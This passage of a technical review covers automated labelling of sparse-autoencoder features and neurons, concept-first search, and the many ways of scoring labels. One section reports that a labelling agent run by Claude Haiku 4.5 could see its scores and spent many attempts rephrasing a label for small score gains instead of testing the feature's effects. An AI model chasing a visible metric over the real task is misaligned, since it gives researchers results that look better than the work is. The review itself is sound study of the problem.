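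After up to four revisions, a revised label ranked first for 64% of 1,600 Gemma 2 features with GPT-4o mini, 79% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando read this as a consistent improvement over one-pass labels. However, the comparison sets one original label against up to four revisions. If there were four revisions and all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time, so the Gemini and Claude results are about what chance would produce. With GPT-4o mini, the original label ranked first in 34% of cases in one layer and 39% in the other, well above the 20% expected by chance. These results give no reason to think that a typical revision is better than the original. Comparing the original label directly with the final one, on prompts not used for revision, would be a better test.

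The measures are also noisy. In one of the paper's examples, the original label is about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but the passages that activate the feature are in informal French. All four revised labels mention the French, which is an improvement. Two of them have nearly the same wording and meaning, but the gap in activation between their positive and negative prompts was 2.24 standard deviations for one and −0.72 for the other. Most of that difference must therefore come from the prompts the agent happened to write.

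Revising a label costs more than generating it in a single pass, though the sums are small. With GPT-4o mini, InterpAgent used 13 calls and about 17,000 tokens per feature, compared with one call and 727 tokens for the original label. This raised the cost per feature from $0.0002 to $0.006, or about $100 for a dictionary of 16,384 features. The paper projects a cost of $0.12 per feature with the stronger GPT-5.4, which is probably too low because the same projection gives only a third of the measured cost for GPT-4o mini.

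### Where one-pass labels fail

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne began with the errors that an agent would have to fix. They ran delphi, the one-pass pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, on a Gemma 2 2B dictionary and checked the labels of the first 50 features by hand. A good label had to cover most of the feature's activations, stay within two short sentences, survive edge cases, have clear limits and mention any clear effect on the output. By these standards 19 of the 50 labels failed:

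| Failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that misses a pattern of paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input when the feature is about the output | 7 | A feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for what a person described in 14 |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |

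They then gave an agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, a tool for each kind of failure. It could sample weak activations as well as strong ones, look up the tokens that a feature promotes, amplify the feature while the model generated text, and save observations for later. It could also test a label with examples that should or should not activate the feature, pairs that differ in one element, and inputs designed to break the label. In one investigation, it wrote sentences about music videos and found that a feature concerned recorded evidence rather than the word "video". For another feature, delphi had picked out the preposition "on", but the agent correctly identified nouns related to television.

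These repairs did not raise the average score. On 27 features, the agent's labels averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and a third score based on text similarity, and delphi's averaged 83.8%. Labels by human experts, who could test prompts and amplify features on Neuronpedia, averaged 67.6%. The agent and delphi each had the best label for 13 features, and the experts had the best label for one.

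The agent could see its scores while it worked, which seems to explain much of the result. In one run it tested four theories over five rounds and then spent 45 attempts rephrasing the label to gain two percentage points. It rarely amplified features, since describing a feature's effect on the output doesn't raise a label's detection or fuzzing score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne improved its instructions, its labels became more like delphi's. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and delphi.

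Parkhamchuk and Payne take the experts' low scores as weak evidence of a ceiling, meaning that many features have no clean one-sentence description. Their examples are more direct evidence of a problem with the scoring. Delphi's label for one feature was just "so far", and it scored 97.5% in detection. An expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date", but it scored 59%, apparently because the scorer had trouble applying the longer rule. Better evidence for a ceiling is that the best label for each feature scored 92% on average where one token accounts for at least half of the feature's activation, but 77% where no token accounts for as much as a tenth. Labelling the whole dictionary of about 16,000 features with this agent would cost between $6,400 and $28,000, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so the agent is better suited to labelling selected features.

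### Two ways to search for a concept

A labelling agent, however accurate, needs a way to find the right feature to examine. In label-first search, every feature in the dictionary is labelled, and the labels are then searched for the concept. Google PAIR, a Google research group, provides a map of 16,384 Gemma Scope features where users can search the labels or browse clusters of similar features. Neuronpedia also lets users search labels. Its pages name the model that wrote each label but do not always show a score for the label's quality. For example, the page for one Gemma 2 2B feature gives the label "trees", written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the note "No Scores".

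Concept-first search needs no labels. The user collects texts with and without the concept, runs them through the model, and ranks the features by how well their activations separate the two groups. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs for the Qwen models, calls such methods contrastive. A simpler version ranks features by their activation on a single text. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a model unexpectedly mixed Chinese into an English answer. Ranking the active features revealed one for Chinese, and suppressing it removed the Chinese while keeping the intended answer.

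The two searches also work well together. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the archived version of Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, mainly used targeted prompts and found that labels made them much more effective. The most active feature on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" was one for that landmark. The next four were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases involving "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The prompt narrowed 34 million features to five candidates, and the labels made it easy to tell them apart.

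The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to compare choosing a feature by its label with choosing it by how well it separates example texts. Its concepts come from the existing labels of Gemma Scope features, and GPT-4o mini wrote texts that express each one. The test set also includes hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept activates the feature more strongly than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The feature whose label supplied the concept averaged 0.75, while picking the feature that best separated the labelled training texts gave 0.91.

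Label-first search did clearly worse in this comparison, even though it had the unusual advantage of using the label itself as the query. Concept-first search may also have benefited from the test design, because the same model wrote the training and test texts, and a feature that responds to that model's writing style could do well on both. Anyone with labelled texts can also detect a concept without an SAE. One way is to subtract the model's average internal state on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. Wu and colleagues found that the resulting direction detected concepts better than SAE features did. The reason to search a dictionary is to find out which features the SAE learned without labelled examples, which a direction fitted to the user's own examples cannot show.

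### How InterpAgent searches

FeatureFinder, the search half of InterpAgent, starts from a concept the user names, such as Spanish, and looks for related features. The agent generates groups of prompts in Spanish and other languages, runs them through the model, and builds a table of activations with one row per prompt and one column per feature. It rescales the rows and takes logarithms so that a few very large activations do not dominate.

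FeatureFinder next compresses each row to at most 200 numbers, links each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours, and divides the resulting graph into clusters of closely linked prompts. If Spanish prompts end up together, the features must carry information about the language. On 500 prompts in each of 20 languages, the clusters matched the languages with an adjusted Rand index of 0.315, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. K-means, a standard clustering method, reached 0.118. But with 200 prompts in each of 17 languages, the same settings produced 271 clusters and an index of only 0.024. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop to the smaller data set. According to the main text, the next step compares the original prompt groups, but according to the appendix, it compares the clusters. The drop matters less if the main text is right.

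That step tests every feature for separability. A rank-sum test asks whether the feature's activations tend to rank higher in the target group than elsewhere, and FeatureFinder adjusts the resulting *p*-value for the number of features tested. A feature stays on the list if the adjusted value is below 0.001 and the gap between the groups is large enough, partly as measured by Cohen's *d*:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

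The difference between the groups' average activations, divided by the typical spread within a group, must exceed 0.3. Finally, a language model checks the remaining candidates for coherence and discards any that do not seem specific and relevant to the concept.

An invented example with three features shows how much the ranking depends on the measure. The user has five Spanish prompts and five in other languages (three English, one French and one Portuguese).

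| Feature | Spanish | English | French | Portuguese | Difference in means | Cohen's *d* | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Spanish | 4, 5, 3, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 1.00 |
| B: the word "Madrid" | 20, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| C: Romance languages | 6, 5, 5, 6, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 6 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.78 |

Difference in means ranks B first because of a single prompt that mentions Madrid. Cohen's *d* and AUROC both rank A first because it is active on every Spanish prompt. The choice of negative prompts matters at least as much as the choice of metric. Without the French and Portuguese prompts, C would separate the groups perfectly, and its *d* of 12.1 would exceed A's 6.9. The search would then return a feature for Romance languages instead of one for Spanish.

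On real prompts, FeatureFinder's statistical tests let through far too many features. For five language families they produced 8,353 candidates, of which the language model kept 69, or 0.8%. For the Semitic group, it kept 6 of 3,394. A difference can be highly statistically significant without being specific to the concept, so most of the selection depends on the judgement of one language model. The same procedure found 13 features for mathematical notation, Python code and harmful content across three layers. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando then showed that the language features and the other 13 were more active on prompts of the right kind than on random ones. The search had selected the features for this difference, so the check adds evidence only if it used new prompts.

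A more independent check used single neurons in a small Python-code model whose connections are mostly zero, which makes its neurons easier to interpret. Other researchers had already traced by hand how this model closes quotation marks and identified four neurons in the first layer. FeatureFinder found two of them, the detectors for double and for single quotes, in under two minutes, while the manual analysis took about a day. It missed one neuron because that neuron responds to both kinds of quote and so does not distinguish double-quote prompts from single-quote ones. It missed the other because that neuron acts at a point in the model that the search did not measure.

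### Chance matches and held-out prompts

None of the three features in the invented example could have passed FeatureFinder's significance test. Ten prompts can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so even a perfect separation has a one-in-252 chance of occurring by luck (*p* ≈ 0.004). In a dictionary of 16,384 features, about 65 would separate the groups perfectly even if every feature were unrelated to Spanish and had a different activation on each prompt. Real features are often zero on most prompts, which makes perfect separation by chance rarer, but the user still couldn't tell a lucky match from a real one.

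Using ten prompts in each group instead of five cuts the expected number of perfect chance matches from 65 to 0.09. Another option is to choose the feature on one set of prompts and test it on a held-out set. Of the 65 features that matched by chance, only about one in 252 would also separate five new prompts from five others, so probably none would pass. A feature that really responds to Spanish would pass again. The held-out score is also a more accurate measure of the chosen feature, because the highest of thousands of noisy scores is nearly always too high.

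Several recent studies follow this rule. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) picks the feature with the largest difference in means on training texts and reports how accurately it detects the concept on test texts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) instead starts from each feature, tries every concept on it, and scores only the best match on the test set.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the share of false matches without a second set of texts. For each feature, the method creates an artificial "knockoff" that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the concept. A feature counts as a match only if it predicts the concept better than its knockoff does, by a margin set to keep false matches below a chosen rate. Enkhbayar tested 512 very active features from the small model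 Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and 129 passed as indicators of positive or negative sentiment. At the chosen rate of 10%, about 13 of these should be false. The other 75% of features may still carry relevant signal, although Enkhbayar concludes that they don't, because a feature can also fail when its signal is weak or when another feature already supplies the same information. The limit on false matches also depends on realistic knockoffs, but Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-shaped distribution, which poorly fits activations that are mostly zero.

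### What the searches miss

Searches that rely on labels are affected by any errors in them. A search of Neuronpedia's labels for negative contractions would have returned the feature that responds only to "can't". A search of delphi's labels for applications would probably have missed the feature that predicts words on that subject, because its label described only the input. A better search engine cannot fix this, but an agent can test the few features that a search returns.

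Concept-first search finds only what someone thought to ask for, as with the neuron that responds to any quotation mark. Users may also be tempted to treat the query as the label. When InterpAgent searched for Spanish, its labelling half examined the top feature and concluded that it responds to Spanish verb forms that express desire, whereas someone who stopped after the search would have labelled it "Spanish".

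Splitting or absorption can also spread a concept over several features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image models, therefore builds a small group of features for each concept. It starts with the best-matching feature, removes what that feature explains, and adds the feature that best accounts for the rest. On the first-letter task of Chanin and colleagues, such a search could in principle add the "short" feature to the one for words that begin with S.

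Held-out prompts do not help when the texts with the concept share some other property, since new texts of the same kind will share it too. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that earlier work would have linked to reasoning. They compared worked solutions with ordinary web text and selected the 100 features with the highest Cohen's *d* in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature, such as "wait" or "let", into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active.

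For 248 of the features that did not react to inserted words, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature might detect and wrote two kinds of counterexample: texts without reasoning that were meant to activate the feature, and paraphrased solutions that were meant not to. All 248 features failed the test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", which Gemini could place in a complaint about a coffee machine. The test is severe, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly would also have failed. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning may be spread across many features. Still, if the search had stopped at the ranking, it would have reported 100 reasoning features for each combination, and held-out solutions from the same source would probably have confirmed them.

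The feature that best indicates a concept may not influence what the model writes. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example chosen to show this contrast. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that ranked first in a statistical search barely changed the probability, but switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. The paper also shows mathematically that activations and outputs on ordinary prompts do not, in general, determine the effect of switching off a feature, because doing so can push the model into states that those prompts never produce.

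The model's gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each part of the internal state. Multiplying this sensitivity by the change that switching off a feature would make to the internal state gives an estimate of the feature's effect on the output. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, this estimate had the right sign in 91–97% of cases where there was an effect, against 17–35% for predictions from the statistical association. On held-out prompts, the sets of features that Guo and colleagues chose by this estimate also had larger average effects when switched off than sets chosen by correlation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) found a similar benefit on AxBench, where selecting features of Gemma 2 9B by their effect on the output nearly tripled the scores for steering the model's writing towards a concept.

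## Testing whether a label predicts the feature

Label scores measure how well a reader who has only the label could predict where the feature is active. Most comparisons between pipelines rely on these scores. Researchers compute them in several ways, and the same label can score well on one test and badly on another.

### Scoring one label in four ways

Suppose a feature is active on "can't" and, more weakly, on "cannot", and the explainer labels it "negative contractions". This invented label has two faults. It leaves out "cannot", which is not a contraction, and it includes "won't", which does not activate the feature. A scorer that applies the label perfectly would make these predictions for eight sentences:

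| Sentence | Highest activation | Prediction from the label |
|---|---|---|
| I can't come tonight | 8 | Active |
| You can't park here | 8 | Active |
| She can't swim | 8 | Active |
| He cannot drive | 4 | Inactive |
| We won't go | 0 | Active |
| The train was late | 0 | Inactive |
| Soup is on the menu | 0 | Inactive |
| They live in Leeds | 0 | Inactive |

In simulation, the method OpenAI used in 2023, the scorer predicts an activation for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the real activations $a_t$:

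$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})(a_t-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}}$$

A perfect simulation scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0. If each word counts as a token and the scorer predicts 8 for every negative contraction and 0 for everything else, the correlation over all 30 words is 0.81. Over the four activating sentences alone, it rises to 0.95 because the mistaken prediction for "won't" is excluded. As Paulo and colleagues point out, researchers have traditionally run simulation only on activating examples, which hides this kind of mistake.

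Detection and fuzzing ask for yes-or-no answers, and balanced accuracy is a natural way to score them:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

The first fraction is the share of active examples the scorer catches, and the second is the share of inactive examples it rejects. With 100 examples of each kind, as in Paulo and colleagues' main tests, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. In detection, the scorer judges whole texts. Given the label "negative contractions", it catches three of the four active sentences and rejects three of the four inactive ones, so the label scores 0.75.

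In fuzzing, the scorer judges marked words, which are the active words in some examples and other words in the rest. If "go" is marked in "We won't go", the scorer correctly rejects it, and the label scores 0.88. If "won't" is marked, the label scores 0.75 again. Fuzzing can therefore miss a fault in the label when the words that would expose it are not marked.

Purity works in the opposite direction. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, have a language model decide which texts fit the label, and then test how well the feature's activation picks out those texts. They rank the texts by activation and compute the average precision:

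$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

At each activation threshold *j*, the recall $r_j$ is the share of fitting texts at or above the threshold, and the precision $p_j$ is the share of texts at or above it that fit. In the example, a threshold of 8 selects the three "can't" sentences, for a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 1. The fourth fitting sentence, which contains "won't", is selected only at a threshold of 0, where all eight sentences count, so recall rises to 1 and precision falls to 0.5. The purity is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.88. If the feature were also active at strength 9 on a ninth sentence, about the city of Darmstadt, purity would fall to 0.67 because the sentence with the strongest activation would not fit the label.

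### Scores for neurons and for features

In OpenAI's 2023 study, only about 0.3% of GPT-2 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. Cammarata, who started that project, writes in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

Paulo and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in newer models, using the same explainer and scorer for both. To make the neurons sparser, and so easier to label, they counted only the most active ones at each token. The table gives median scores:

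| Units labelled | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Random labels scored 0.51, so the typical Llama neuron label was hardly better than a random one. Feature labels did much better, although an accuracy of 0.76 still means getting about one example in four wrong. The larger Gemma dictionary scored slightly higher than the smaller one, as one would expect if its features are narrower and easier to describe.

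The score also depends on the scorer, the model that simulates the features. The median correlation was 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.29 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.26 with Llama 3.1 8B. A stronger scorer predicts a feature better from the same label, so scores from studies with different scorers are not directly comparable.

### Disagreement between scores, and their cost

Across 800 Gemma labels, fuzzing scores correlated fairly well with both simulation and detection scores (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.73). Simulation and detection correlated much less with each other (0.44), because simulation mostly tests whether the scorer can find the active tokens, while detection tests whether it can recognise the kind of text they occur in.

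The same label can score well on one test and badly on another. A label about verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.90 in fuzzing, because the scorer accepted the marked "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". It scored 0.43 in detection, worse than guessing, because almost any sentence contains such a verb and the label doesn't specify the context in which the feature activates. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation. The scorer could distinguish a marked web address from other marked text but could not predict which parts of the address activate the feature.

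Paulo and colleagues also tested two cheaper scores. Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query and measures whether a small model places it closer to the active texts than to the inactive ones. Surprisal scoring asks how much the label *z* helps a language model predict a text *x*, compared with a stock label $\tilde{z}$ ("Various unrelated sentences"):

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

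A good label should help more on active texts than on inactive ones. Embedding and surprisal scoring both use AUROC as the score. They agreed with each other (0.79) but much less with simulation (0.28 for embedding and 0.15 for surprisal).

People then rated 81 of the labels on a four-point scale, where the lowest rating meant the label was unrelated to the text and the highest meant it described the active tokens. Fuzzing scores matched these ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59), surprisal (0.34) and embedding (0.32). However, the ratings measure only how well a label fits a given text, so a label can get the highest rating even if it also fits many texts in which the feature is inactive.

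Cost is the main argument for the yes-or-no tests. Paulo and colleagues estimate the following costs for scoring 100,000 features on 100 examples each:

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
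| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which providers of closed models do not reveal. Embedding scoring would cost about $50. Paulo and colleagues recommend it for rough sorting, and suggest using fuzzing and detection together to evaluate the labels themselves.

### Rare features

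Balanced accuracy gives active and inactive examples equal weight, but in ordinary text nearly every example is inactive. Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in 10,000, and a scorer using its label catches 90% of the active tokens and wrongly flags 5% of the inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.925, well above the medians in the tables. In a million tokens, the feature is active on 100. The scorer finds 90 of these and flags another 49,995 tokens by mistake, so the share of its positives that are right is

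$$\frac{90}{90 + 49{,}995} \approx 0.2\%$$

The scorer marks about 5% of all tokens as fitting the label, while the feature responds to 0.01% of them. If the scorer is applying the label correctly, the label is several hundred times too broad.

The numbers in this example are not extreme, since Paulo and colleagues report that a typical feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. Even a label with no false alarms in 100 inactive examples could have a false-alarm rate of 3%, at 95% confidence, and then only 0.3% of its positive predictions would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the rate would have to be 0.009%, and confirming that would take more than 30,000 random inactive examples per feature.

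Balanced scores are still useful for ranking labels or spotting useless ones, but they can't show that a label predicts where the feature will be active in ordinary text. Close counterexamples like those of Ma and colleagues help more than larger numbers of random negatives. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking counterexamples from features with similar decoder directions, and cite earlier work in which many labels were not specific enough to distinguish such features.

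### Faults in the label and faults in the feature

A low score can mean that the explainer described a clear feature badly, in which case the remedy is a better explainer. It can also mean that the feature responds to such a mixture of things that no short label would fit, and then the dictionary needs improving. Puri and colleagues designed FADE to distinguish these cases by giving each label four scores.

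For clarity, a language model writes texts that express the label, and FADE compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random natural text. For responsiveness, the language model instead rates natural texts, some of which activate the feature strongly and some weakly, by whether the concept in the label is absent, partly present or clearly present. FADE discards the partly present cases and compares the other two groups. Both scores use the same formula:

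$$G = |2P - 1|$$

Here *P* is the AUROC for separating the two groups by the feature's activation. If *P* is 0.9, the score is 0.8. Because of the absolute value, neurons that represent a concept by strongly negative activations can also score highly. Purity uses the same rated texts as responsiveness. The fourth score, faithfulness, concerns the model's output.

One feature in the paper responds to the expression "under someone's belt" and has the label "belt". Natural texts that activate it contain the word, so responsiveness and purity are high. Clarity is low, presumably because a model asked to write about belts will write about clothing. The feature is fine, but its label needs to be more specific. A second feature responds to "each" but also to many unrelated words, and has low clarity and low purity. A third feature's label describes its main concept correctly, and only purity is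 low, which Puri and colleagues interpret as a sign of polysemanticity.

Low purity does not prove that the feature is at fault. FADE allows a feature to respond to several unrelated things if the label lists them all, so a longer label might raise the score. Rewriting the label is a more direct test. Puri and colleagues did this for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose earlier labels came from an explainer trained to achieve high simulation scores. The new labels had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. Since the neurons were the same, the earlier labels must have caused part of the problem.

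The existing labels also show that an explainer trained on a single score can produce labels that do poorly on other scores. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity. The 10% with the best simulation scores were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity.

FADE depends on a language model's ratings, and rare concepts cause trouble here too. Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini, the model they usually use for rating, with the larger GPT-4o. The smaller model's ratings matched in 93% of the cases where GPT-4o rated the concept absent, 79% where it was clearly present and 45% where it was partly present, so it is sensible to leave out the partial cases. But GPT-4o rated the concept absent in about 243,000 texts and clearly present in only about 20,000. Disagreement on 7% of the absent cases therefore affects some 16,000 texts.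 If GPT-4o mini rated even a quarter of those as clearly present, they would noticeably distort the purity scores.

### Predicting what a feature causes

Apart from faithfulness, all the scores so far concern where a feature is active. A label can predict this well and still be wrong about what the feature does. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues showed this for neurons, using the labels OpenAI's pipeline had written for GPT-2.

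A label can be tested as two separate claims. The first is that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. The second is that the neuron carries the concept through the model's computation. If so, replacing the neuron's activation with its value from a different input should make the model behave as if the concept had changed. When researchers tested labels from OpenAI's method in both ways, even the labels in which the method had most confidence were often wrong about activation, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the labels implied. The causal effect may be weak partly because other neurons carry the same information, so changing one makes little difference. But anyone who used such a label to choose which neuron to edit would have been misled.

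FADE's faithfulness score measures something easier, namely whether changing the feature can steer the model towards the concept. The model continues random texts with the feature multiplied by various factors, and a judge decides which continuations express the concept. If $R_0$ is the share that do so with the feature set to zero, and $R_{max}$ is the largest share for any factor, then

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

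If the share is 10% at zero and 55% at the best factor, the score is 0.5. The formula takes the best of several factors, so chance variation between them raises the score.

Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring controls the strength of the intervention more carefully. A strong enough intervention makes any feature look easy to explain, because the model repeats the same few words. Paulo and colleagues define strength as the average KL divergence between the model's normal and altered next-token predictions, and compare features only at equal strength.

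For each feature, the procedure takes 40 passages that activate it, spread evenly over weak and strong activations, and cuts each one off at the first active token. Ten go to the explainer, which sees the tokens that became more likely under the intervention and writes a label such as "numbers". The other 30 are for scoring. The model continues each passage by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. The scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, then reads each continuation followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the pipeline records how likely the scorer thinks the label is to come next:

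$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{amplified text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

If the label typically has a probability of 2% after an amplified text and 0.5% after a normal one, *S* is ln 4, or about 1.4. A common label, such as "numbers", doesn't get a higher *S* just for being common, because its probability is high after both texts.

In Gemma 2 9B, labels scored higher on their own features than when the researchers shuffled them among features, and features of a trained SAE scored higher than those of a random one. Scores were higher in later layers, probably because these are closer to the output. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have clearer effects in layer 32, but not in every layer. In early layers, nearly all intervention scores were low, and in the last layer they had little relation to fuzzing scores.

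Eight tokens are enough to reveal a feature that promotes certain words, but probably too few to reveal one that affects the course of an argument. Amplifying a feature also cannot show whether the model depends on it, because a feature can push the model towards a topic when amplified and still be unnecessary for the model's normal treatment of that topic. Paulo and colleagues describe a second version of the experiment that comes closer to testing this by setting the feature to zero.

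### The dispute over single neurons

Low scores for neurons were one of the main reasons researchers turned to SAEs. In an essay, Cammarata, now at the AI start-up Goodfire, argues that these scores came largely from poor tools and misreading the evidence, and that networks do not pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron for lack of room. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

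Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in the late layers of Inception v1, the image model with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, to faults in the architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. After retraining the model with later improvements to the architecture, but with the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest should have had the most mixed neurons if lack of room caused superposition, but their neurons instead covered broader categories, such as all cars rather than particular kinds of car.

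For language models, the main figures come from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate directions. About 90% of these directions had one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The offshoots supposedly arise as a neuron extends what it already does. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". These meanings would look unrelated to someone who saw only the final examples.

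Such cases also show how much the 90% figure depends on judgement. Cammarata acknowledges that it changes with how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also seemed to have several unrelated functions, because the labelling tool had looked only at the preceding text and missed that the neuron often predicts the word "boat".

The rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much the tools improved, because the model and the definition of an interpretable neuron also changed. Paulo and colleagues found that neurons in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 also scored poorly, so illegible neurons are not limited to old models. But their study used one-pass labels and sampled weak activations as often as strong ones. Isolating the effect of the tools would require applying the new methods to GPT-2's neurons, or OpenAI's 2023 method to Qwen's.

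Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaces the audit with prediction tests. Agents ran experiments on neurons in the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is far better than Paulo and colleagues' detection scores for neurons, but the same objection about random negatives applies. The follow-up attributes most of a neuron's influence to its most extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If 3% of passages were active and the judge were equally accurate on active and inactive passages, 37% of the passages it labelled active would be correct. The problem is milder than for SAE features because neurons are active more often.

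A second test is harder to pass with a vague description. Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then substituted activations simulated from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that the method could in principle repair. A description that named only the right topic would be unlikely to repair as much, because the repair depends on getting individual tokens right.

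There is also evidence that older labels missed what neurons do to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automatic label, written from the inputs that activate it, does not mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. Together with the relabelling in FADE, this evidence makes it likely that the tools caused a good part of the low scores.

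Critics doubted how much follows from the essay, in reactions collected by *MIT Technology Review* and summarised by the news site Newsroom America (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of Huang and colleagues' paper, called the argument little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic picture, and estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. Cammarata accepted that it is not a full solution and that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question. Tigges and colleagues later published their tests, which address the criticism that the argument is a hunch better than they address the other criticisms.

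Even if neurons are legible, there might be too many of them to be useful. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92% of the neuron activations they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss within that 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. That averages about 4,600 per layer across the largest model's 62 layers, compared with the 10 to 150 active features that the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries are designed to have. The comparison is rough because SAEs also have reconstruction errors, but a full account of one prediction would clearly need far more neuron labels than feature labels. inneratom-ai did not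 test the 90% figure but plans to do so in a separate labelling study.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the argument may not extend to the residual stream, where many SAEs operate. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Linsefors does not expect it in MLP neurons, because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, neurons could be read directly, but the residual stream would still need a learned dictionary.

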